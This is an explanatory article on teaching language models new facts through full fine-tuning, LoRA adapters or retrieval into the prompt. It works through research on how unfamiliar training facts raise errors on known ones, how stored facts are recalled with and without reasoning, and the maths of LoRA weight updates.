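# Fine-tuning or lightweight adapters for teaching a language model new facts: cost, weight changes and factual accuracy

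## What it means to update a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost everything it can state about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on, which ends at some date and leaves out unpublished material. A model with training text up to October 2023 cannot name the winners of the 2024 Olympics, and it will not have the contents of a hospital's internal protocols. Updating a model means getting it to answer questions like these correctly. More training is the obvious method, but practitioners often advise against it.

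### Where a model keeps a fact

A model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, the model makes a prediction, and the training procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave the words "Madrid is located in" to Pythia-1B, a small research model with about a billion weights. The model assigned "the" a probability of 0.499, "Spain" 0.079 and "a" 0.069. The fact appears only as a raised probability for "Spain", which is still less likely than the filler word "the". When researchers write that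 a model "knows" where Madrid is, they mean roughly that it gives the right answer when asked in a suitable way.

Models learn most such facts in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the prediction exercise over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so nobody repeats pretraining to add a few facts. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on plain documents is usually called continued pretraining. The dataset may instead consist of questions paired with answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues,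 2024) gives a typical pair, "Where is Paris located?" and "France". Training on this pair adjusts the weights until "France" becomes the likely output after that question.

Most current models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the numbers representing the word "in" can include information about "Madrid". Feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) process each position separately and have more weights. If a list of *d* numbers represents each position, a typical attention layer has 4*d*² weights and a typical feed-forward layer has 8*d*², or two-thirds of the total.

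Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out what all those weights might be for. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(**x**) = *f*(**x** · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

where **x** represents the text so far at one position, and *K* and *V* are two matrices of weights. Each row of *K* (a key) acts as a pattern detector: the better **x** matches it, the larger the resulting number. The function *f* typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row of *V* (a value) then pushes the prediction towards certain next words, in proportion to how well its key matched. Geva and colleagues drew 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text fragments that set off each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to phrases ending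 in "base" or "bases" in a military sense, another to text about television shows. A typical input sets off hundreds of these memories in every layer, though, so it would be wrong to picture Madrid's country sitting in a single cell.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) offers a hypothesis about how a stored fact reaches the output. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, working at the last token of the subject ("Madrid"), output what the model has stored about that subject. Attention in the higher layers then copies the sum of these outputs to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. But feed-forward layers apparently also store common phrasings such as "in the", which can outweigh a fact. When Chen and colleagues replaced feed-forward weights in Pythia-1B with a simplified approximation, the probability of "the" as the next word in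 the Madrid prompt fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. As a first approximation, it is still reasonably accurate to say that facts sit mostly in the feed-forward layers.

### Three ways to supply a new fact

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) invented a place called Bergadena and trained a model on the statement that it is in Greece. They used an invented place because real ones like Madrid already appear thousands of times in every model's training data. There are three ways to make a model answer "Greece" when asked about Bergadena.

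The most direct way to update a model is full fine-tuning, which trains it on the new fact and lets every weight change. Another method uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix the user chooses. The remaining option requires no training. The user writes "Bergadena is a city in Greece" in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks the question underneath.

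A person can supply a single fact or article by hand, by pasting it into the prompt. OpenAI's tutorial *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022) gives an example. When asked who won the most gold medals at the 2024 Summer Olympics, GPT-4o replied that its training data ended before the Games. When the Wikipedia article on the Games was pasted above a similar question, it correctly named the United States and China, which tied at 40.

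Pasting stops working when there are thousands of documents and no one knows in advance which one holds the answer. Retrieval automates finding the relevant text and adding it to the prompt. In the version OpenAI describes, a program cuts the documents into short sections and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The program then embeds each incoming question, ranks the sections by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model receives only those sections, so retrieval doesn't help if the ranking misses the section on Bergadena.

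*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods in a common notation. Here *M* is the model, *x* is the question and θ represents the original weights. The table adapts the survey's comparison, using Δθ for a change to the original weights and φ for an adapter's weights.

| Method | What produces the answer | Training cost | Speed in use | Main weakness |
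|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | *M*(*x*; θ + Δθ) | High | No extra cost | Knowledge is fixed again after training; risk of forgetting |
| Adapter | *M*(*x*; θ, φ) | Low | Almost unaffected | Sensitive to the quality of the training data |
| Retrieval into the prompt | *M*(retrieved text, *x*; θ) | None, but needs a search system | Slower | Depends on the quality of the search |

The entries are approximate. Song and colleagues write that freezing the original weights "seeks to preserve" earlier knowledge, but this describes a goal, and experiments are needed to show whether an adapter achieves it. The methods can also be used together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers using both continual fine-tuning and outside databases of recent facts to keep deployed models current.

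The survey also lists a fourth method, prompt optimisation, which means searching for instructions that get better answers from an unchanged model. It can only bring out information already in the weights, and an ordinary model's weights contain nothing that places Bergadena in Greece.

### Style, access and new facts

"We want the model to learn our material" can mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about fine-tuning seems to come from confusing them.

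One aim of updating a language model is to teach it a style or a task, which need not involve new facts. A shop may want its chatbot to answer in the shop's own tone, or a researcher may want one-word answers instead of paragraphs. In the researcher's case, a model that already places Madrid in Spain learns only to shorten its answer to "Spain".

Another aim of updating a model is to help it recall facts it has already stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often wrong answers come from missing facts and how often from failure to recall stored ones. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, using two phrasings in each direction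 (which club hosted the band's first gig, and which band played its first gig at the club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Training a model on such facts again may not address the cause of its errors.

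That result does not carry over to private or recent material. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to have trained their models on it. A model has no stored knowledge of a hospital's protocols or of Bergadena.

The last aim is to add facts the model never had. Here too, a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on invented capitals in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed those sentences almost perfectly, but got none right when the same facts were prompted as a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A second model, first trained on other capitals in five different wordings and then given identical training on the new facts, answered 97.7% of the list entries correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly separates recall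 from recognition, and finds that the two appear at different points in training. A single accuracy figure can therefore leave out much of what a model has learned.

### The advice to fine-tune for style only

The standard advice is to fine-tune for style and tasks, and to put facts in the prompt. An early and often repeated version comes from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom the software developer Simon Willison quoted in April 2023. Sanders said fine-tuning is "better suited to teaching specialized tasks or styles" and "less reliable for factual recall". OpenAI's tutorial compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, since the model may later forget or misremember details, and compares putting text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes.

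OpenAI has since marked the tutorial as archived and possibly outdated, but its current guidance is similar. Its *Model optimization* guide recommends fine-tuning for tasks such as classification and producing output in a set format, and tells developers to put private or up-to-date information in the prompt. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it barred organisations new to the service from creating training jobs, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from creating them.

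Gekhman and colleagues found that during fine-tuning, models learn unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and that as they learn the unfamiliar facts, they make more errors on facts they already knew. The researchers concluded that models get most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, began with a comparison that appears to strongly support the advice. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, from formal to sycophantic, and a separate model matched the replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. They then fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, and it answered 11% of the questions about those events correctly. Both experiments used LoRA, so they don't show how well full fine-tuning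 would have done.

But Zhao and colleagues then argue that the split between style and knowledge is "a distinction without a difference". Small steps lead from one to the other, from writing British English, to writing as if you were British, to acting as an athlete playing for England, to acting as if England had won the World Cup. The last involves a false fact, but it is hard to say where in the series style became fact. The tone and fact experiments also differed in other ways. A tone amounts to perhaps five bits of information, while the articles held hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone test used the same kind of exchange as the training data, whereas in the fact test a model trained on long articles had to answer questions. Across some 4,000 further fine-tuning runs, the format of the training data and the kind of information mattered a great deal, but it mattered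 little whether the information concerned a real thing in the world or a persona for the model to adopt.

On this evidence, the advice is more accurate about what tends to happen when someone fine-tunes a model on a collection of documents than about what fine-tuning can do.

### Hallucination and forgetting

The main worry about training a language model on new facts is that it will start getting old ones wrong. Kaplan and colleagues call this hallucination, a word that ordinarily covers any confident false answer. They use it only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning and places it in Greece afterwards, but not if it guesses wrong about a village it never had right.

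To apply this definition, researchers need to find out which facts a model could already recall. They ask it closed-book questions, which it must answer from its weights with no text supplied, and repeat each question many times. Gekhman and colleagues call a fact unknown if the model never gives the right answer, and known if it sometimes does. When asked where Benedict is, their model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County. They then score the fine-tuned model on exact matches with the right answer, so "I don't know" would count as an error. A falling score therefore shows that the model is giving fewer correct answers, but not necessarily that it is inventing more false ones.

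Forgetting is the broader term and covers any loss of knowledge or skill that the model had before the new training. Kaplan and colleagues treat the Milan kind of error as "factual forgetting", so in their work the two words describe the same event. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics, then measured forgetting as lower scores on multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A model could maintain its scores on those tests and still make the Milan error. When two studies disagree about whether a method reduces forgetting, the first thing to check is whether they tested the same kind of loss.

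Accuracy also depends on which facts are tested. A model that has learned 500 new facts and lost 300 old ones is more accurate on a test of the new facts and less accurate on a test of the old ones, and its users may care about either. Anyone choosing between full fine-tuning, an adapter and putting the facts in the prompt therefore needs to know what each method costs, both to set up and for each question asked, what it changes inside the model, and whether it raises or lowers accuracy across old and new facts together.

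## Choosing which facts to train on

When a hospital trains a model to answer questions about its protocols, much of the material is not new to the model. A sepsis protocol, for example, repeats general medicine that is common in pretraining text, but also gives a ward's telephone extension that no model can have seen. The model is trained to reproduce both, but they can have opposite effects on its accuracy, so it makes sense to separate the familiar facts from the new ones before choosing a method or a budget.

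### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) devised a procedure for sorting facts called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They write each fact as a question with a short answer, then put the question to the model in ten different prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. The examples show a model that has not been fine-tuned what kind of reply to give. The researchers vary them because a model may get a fact right after one set of examples and wrong after another.

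The model answers each prompt 17 times. One answer is greedy, meaning that the program takes the most probable token at every step, so repeating the prompt gives the same answer. The other 16 are sampled, meaning that the program draws tokens at random but favours the probable ones, so less likely answers can also appear. This gives 170 answers per fact, and the fact's category depends on how many are right.

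| Category (SliCK's name) | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly known (HighlyKnown) | Right under all ten prompts | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| Half-known (MaybeKnown) | Right under some prompts | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known (WeaklyKnown) | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
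| Unknown (Unknown) | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

For some prompts about Toledo District, in Belize, the model's greedy answer was Belmopan, the national capital. It named a city in the right country but needed a favourable prompt to give the correct town. Gekhman and colleagues report that 36% of the facts in their data were unknown, though their printed totals give a figure closer to 34%.

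The number of categories is a convention. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses five levels for facts from the same source, based on the share of sentence templates that the model completes correctly. Guessing is a bigger problem. Kaplan and colleagues ran SliCK on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 20 prompts of three examples each. It classed 35.6% of capitals as unknown to the model, but only 7.9% of the countries in which places lie. There are about 200 countries, and a place name often hints at the language spoken there, so the model probably guessed some of the "known" countries correctly during repeated sampling. Sorting should be more accurate for facts such as telephone extensions or dosages, which have far more possible answers.

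### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then measured how each category of facts affects training. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and closed-book questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Benedict located?" The training questions covered 12 relations, such as a place's location or a region's capital. The researchers kept every training set the same size and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all, filling the rest with known facts. Keeping the size fixed let them separate the effect of the new facts from the effect of having more data.

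They scored each model twice. The first score was taken at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked, after roughly five to ten epochs (passes through the training data). The second was taken after 50 epochs, by which time the model had converged and reproduced every training answer, including those to the unknown facts.

The test questions covered facts that were not in the training set, so the test measures how well models still use what they learned in pretraining. About a third of the test facts were unknown to the models before fine-tuning, and they still missed nearly all of these afterward. A score in the low forties should therefore be judged against a practical maximum of about 67%.

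The model was much slower to fit unknown facts than known ones, where fitting a fact means learning to give the training answer to its training question. When the researchers trained the model on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy on the development questions peaked when it had fitted most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model gradually fitted the remaining unknown facts.

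Even with early stopping, models scored lower when their training sets contained more unknown facts. But the sets were all the same size, so those with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained again on the known ones alone. With early stopping, the scores hardly changed, so the unknown facts had been close to neutral and the lower scores came from having fewer known facts. At convergence, the models trained without unknown facts did better, and the gap widened as the share of unknown facts in the original set increased.

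When the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% at convergence. Some test facts were firmly known, meaning that the model had got them right under every prompt before fine-tuning. These facts were not in the training data, yet accuracy on them fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% at convergence.

### What each fitted fact adds or costs

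The researchers summarised the results in a linear formula, which they fitted to test accuracy across all their training sets and at different points in training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted / all examples)

The first number in the formula, 36.9, is the predicted score, in per cent, of a model that has not yet fitted any examples. Suppose the training set has 10,000 examples, half known and half unknown, and the model has fitted all 5,000 known facts and 1,000 of the unknown ones. The known facts, half of the set, add 7.3 × 0.5, or 3.65 points. The fitted unknown facts, a tenth of the set, subtract 8.3 × 0.1, or 0.83 points, so the predicted score is about 39.7%. If training continues until the model has fitted all 5,000 unknown facts, the subtraction grows to 4.15 points and the predicted score falls to 36.4%, slightly below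 the starting score. By this estimate, fitting one unknown fact cancels the benefit of fitting slightly more than one known fact.

The formula predicts whether accuracy will rise or fall better than it predicts the accuracy itself. For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% at convergence, both above the predictions. For a set of only unknown facts, all of them fitted, the formula gives 28.6%, but the measured figure was 25.8%. It is therefore not suitable for forecasting the score of a planned training run, and its coefficients would also be different for another model. The sign of each term and the similar size of the two terms do seem reliable.

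Results from models trained only on known facts suggest that the unknown facts themselves cause the damage estimated by the formula, rather than the longer training needed to learn them. Kaplan and colleagues reran the comparison by training Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 firmly known facts, with either 8,000 unknown facts or none added. With the unknown facts included, accuracy on other firmly known facts peaked at 93% and then declined by about 15 percentage points, levelling off once the model had learned the new facts. Without them, it stayed at about 95% throughout.

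Training on unfamiliar facts about one subject can also reduce accuracy on others. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on seven relations that were absent from training and found the same pattern at less than half the strength, with coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0.

### What to keep, drop or relabel

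If the aim of training is to teach a style or a task, these results support removing the unknown facts from the training data. Removing them barely lowers accuracy when training stops early, and it protects against the loss of accuracy when training runs longer. Stopping early gives much of the same protection without any sorting of facts, provided there is a good set of development questions for deciding when to stop.

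Neither filtering nor early stopping helps much with the hospital's telephone extensions. Filtering removes the facts that the hospital wanted to add, and early stopping kept the unknown facts harmless in this experiment largely because the model had not learned them yet. Under ordinary fine-tuning, then, the damage occurred as the model learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues have since weakened that link considerably by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself.

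Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". This teaches the model no new facts, but it reduces wrong answers. Trained on the half-and-half set with this change, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all test questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary model. Losing some right answers to avoid many wrong ones is reasonable for a medical assistant, but perhaps not for a quiz. Accuracy on the answered questions didn't fall with further training.

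It also helps to select among the known facts. With early stopping, training only on half-known facts gave 43.6% accuracy, the best result of any single category, compared with 40.5% for firmly known facts. Most of the difference came from half-known facts in the test, on which accuracy was 69.9% after training on other half-known facts and 60.1% after training on firmly known ones. Apparently the model learns something general from training on half-known facts and applies it to other half-known facts.

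Kaplan and colleagues found that training Qwen 2.5-1.5B only on firmly known facts lowered its accuracy on weakly known ones from around 15% to 4 or 5%. When the training set included unknown facts, accuracy fell most on half-known facts, from 64% to 43%, compared with a drop of about 13 points on firmly known ones. Testing only facts the model knew perfectly will therefore understate the damage. It is worth setting aside both half-known and firmly known facts for testing before training begins.

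### Missing, or stored and hard to recall

SliCK labels a fact "unknown" when the model gave no right answer in 170 attempts. If the fact is a ward's telephone extension, the model surely hasn't stored it, but it may have stored a fact that was on the public web before its training ended. A missing fact has to come from training or from the prompt, whereas a stored one may need only a better way of asking.

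Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts by comparing a model's output with the information in its internal computations. They gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They scored every distinct answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability it assigned to the answer. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside the model as it processed the question and answer.

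For any scoring method *S*, they defined the model's knowledge of a question *q* as the share of pairs, one right answer *a* and one wrong answer *b*, that the method puts in the correct order:

*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (number of pairs)

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" an output probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. The acceptable answer ranked higher in only three of the eight pairs, so *K* was 0.375. The probe ranked both acceptable answers above all four wrong ones, for a *K* of 1, so the model contained information distinguishing the bus from the engine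 that its output probabilities did not reflect.

Averaged over the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best of the output-based scores. The gap varied a lot, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. What matters most for sorting facts is a smaller group. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Dividing one figure by the other, about one in six of the facts that a sampling test would file as unknown may have been in the weights. (A stricter count, which also required the model to assign the correct answer a probability below 0.01, gave 7.2% of all questions.)

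It is unclear how much to trust a probe. A probe is a separately trained model, and it could be detecting something that is only correlated with being right. Calderon and colleagues avoided probes for roughly this reason. Their test, in which the model completes the original Wikipedia passage, also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. It is reassuring that these two different approaches both find a good number of stored facts that a model fails to give when asked.

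Calderon and colleagues also found that models more often fail to recall stored facts when the facts are obscure or the question reverses the order of the source text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the sample and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. GPT-5 scored 74% on reversed questions and 82.9% on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were generally no harder for the models than direct ones, so the models could recognise the answer but failed to produce it.

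Whether an unknown fact is missing from a model or only hard to retrieve depends heavily on the model's size. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. People who fine-tune a model themselves often choose a small one, and the facts a small model doesn't know are usually missing. In the largest models, unknown facts on encyclopaedic subjects are more often stored but hard to retrieve.

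### What changes when a model reasons first

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing out reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts. One would expect reasoning to help with arithmetic but do little for a question such as who was the tenth king of Nepal, which has nothing to work out. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both settings, so any difference must come from how well the model retrieves what it has stored.

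They asked 2,000 factual questions, sampled up to 100 answers to each, and counted how many questions got at least one right answer among the first *k*. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at large *k* than for a single answer. For Qwen3-32B on the harder set, it nearly doubled in some cases. The advantage didn't shrink as the number of attempts grew, as it would have if reasoning only made likely answers likelier, because the model without reasoning would eventually have produced the same answers. Reasoning therefore lets a model recall some facts that it practically can't recall otherwise.

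Two mechanisms seem to be at work. One is that processing extra tokens, even empty ones, gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers still rose, from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on the harder set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the easier one. On the harder set, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler reduced accuracy. Filler never did as well as real reasoning on either set.

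The rest comes from the content of the reasoning. While reasoning, models tend to recall related facts, which make the answer easier to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it that list without the statement that revealed the answer. Meaningless text of similar length did not have that effect.

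SliCK sorts facts using answers a model gives without reasoning first, so it will classify too many facts as unknown if the model is going to reason when people use it. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models fail to recall roughly 11–12% of facts even with reasoning, about a third to a half of the share they miss without it. It seems sensible to sort facts under the same conditions in which the model will be used, or at least to retest the unknown ones with reasoning switched on. Reasoning is slower and costs more per answer, but the total cost is moderate. Calderon and colleagues estimate that a full profile of a frontier model on their 2,150 facts costs around $500, with ten questions per fact and eight answers to each question.

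False facts that a reasoning model recalls can also lead it to a wrong answer. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check the intermediate facts in the reasoning. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every intermediate fact was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because difficult questions produce more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. If fine-tuning has damaged a model's knowledge of neighbouring facts, the model may well use the damaged facts in its reasoning. That would make training on unknown facts more harmful for reasoning models than the 2024 experiment suggests. But reasoning might also recover some of the knowledge the model seems to have lost, and I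 don't know which effect is larger.

Some stored facts may need a different kind of training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. The method adds no new information, but it made a model reliably give correct answers that it had previously given only rarely, provided that it sometimes produced them during training. Such facts fit SliCK's weakly known category fairly well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could on recall questions, and that reinforcement learning can improve this too.

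If a model never produces a fact, simple tests can help show whether it has stored the fact anyway. The tester can offer the answer among several choices or supply the passage that leads up to it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes giving the model only the first token of the answer and seeing whether it completes the rest. Since any first token narrows the possibilities, the test compares the true one with false ones that start equally plausible answers of the same type. These tests aren't worth running for Bergadena or the hospital's telephone list. In Calderon and colleagues' data, reasoning produced correct answers for at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not stored, and some of those answers were probably inference or good guesses.

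### How far the 2024 experiment carries

Gekhman and colleagues' result comes from one 2023 model, but that is a weaker reason for caution now that Kaplan and colleagues have found the same rise and fall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In those two models, training on unknown facts left accuracy on firmly known ones 11–12 points lower than training without them. All three models are fairly small and answer without reasoning, so the size of the effect in a large reasoning model is unknown.

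Exact-match scoring can cause errors in both the sorting and the test. A program that compares strings counts "New York City" as wrong if the dataset has "NYC". In the Volvo example, the dataset's answer was "Volvo Buses", and in 1,000 attempts the model produced "Volvo" but never the full name. Exact matching would classify that fact as unknown, although most people would have accepted the reply. *Inside-Out* used a language model to judge whether answers meant the same thing, and anyone sorting a private collection should probably do the same. Under exact matching, a model can appear to lose a fact during fine-tuning when it has only changed how it words the answer.

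Even when a drop in test performance is real, the model's weights may still contain the missing fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines whether a fine-tuned model can still recognise answers it no longer gives. Whether the fact is still there hardly matters to a user who gets the wrong answer, but it matters to someone hoping to repair the model.

The experiment probably differs most from ordinary use in the kind of facts it trains on. Each fact in EntityQuestions links one subject to one short answer and is unrelated to the others. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly used closed-book questions of this sort and mixed different types of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm. A sepsis protocol has steps, conditions and exceptions that depend on one another, and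 a model may know only some of them. SliCK can sort such a document only after someone has broken it into questions, and a model that answers every question correctly may still put the steps in the wrong order.

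## How full fine-tuning and adapters change the weights

Once the hospital has chosen its facts, training has to turn them into changes to the model's weights. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, can start from the same example and the same error, but from the first step they change the model differently.

### A training step in full fine-tuning

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix *W* turns a list of numbers **x**, representing one position in the text, into another list, *W***x**. Suppose a training pair consists of the question "Where is Bergadena?" and the answer "Greece", and the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.001. The training program computes the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.7, and at 1 it would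 be zero.

The program then works backwards through the network to find how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The results for one matrix form its gradient *G*, which has the same shape as *W*. Full fine-tuning moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

*W*₁ = *W* − η*G*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most training programs use Adam, a refinement that adjusts each weight's step according to its recent gradients, but the simple version is enough to show how full fine-tuning and adapters differ.

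For a single position in the text, *G* is the product of two lists of numbers, the error signal **g** at the matrix's output and the input **x**. For a different input **z**, the training step changes the matrix's output by −η**g**(**x** · **z**), where **x** · **z** measures how much the two inputs overlap. Questions about Milan and Bergadena probably produce inputs that overlap a good deal, so the step that teaches the model about Bergadena can also push its answer about Milan towards "Greece".

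### The same step with LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that adapting a model takes a much simpler change than its full set of weights would allow. They froze *W* and added the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank *r* is 16, then *A* is 16 by 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 by 16. *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16. *B* uses only those 16 to compute 4,096 output numbers, which the model adds to the output of *W*.

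The user chooses α, a constant that scales the adapter's effect. Hu and colleagues divided α by the rank, *r*, so that changing the rank would require less retuning.

Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. The product *BA* is then zero, so the model's first prediction is exactly the one it would have made without the adapter. The program passes the error back through *W* as before, but updates only *A* and *B*. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derived the two gradients:

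gradient of *B* = (α/*r*)*GA*ᵀ

gradient of *A* = (α/*r*)*B*ᵀ*G*

Since *B* is zero, the gradient of *A* is zero too, and only *B* moves in the first step. (If *A* also started at zero, neither matrix would ever move.) After that step the adapted matrix is

*W*′₁ = *W* − η(α/*r*)²*GA*ᵀ*A*

This is the full fine-tuning step with *G* multiplied by *A*ᵀ*A*, which keeps only the part of the gradient along the *r* random directions in *A*.

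In a small example, a 2-by-2 matrix has a gradient with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and a rank-1 adapter has *A* = (1, 1) and α = 1. In the first step, full fine-tuning changes the matrix's rows by −η(1, 0) and −η(0, 2), while LoRA changes them by −η(1, 1) and −η(2, 2). Two of the four weights have a gradient of zero, so full fine-tuning doesn't change them, but LoRA does because this adapter can't change one column without changing the other. From the second step on, *A* changes too, so the adapter isn't limited to its random starting directions, though it is still limited to *r* directions at a time.

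### Counting the trained weights

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 weights. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many.

The same sum can be done for a whole model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-weight version. This version has 32 layers, represents each position with 4,096 numbers, and widens these to 14,336 inside the feed-forward layers. Its key and value matrices are narrower than its query matrix because 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide. Its feed-forward layers have three matrices instead of the usual two.

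| Matrix in each layer | Shape | Original weights | LoRA weights at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Attention: key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Attention: value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward: up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
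| Feed-forward: down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |
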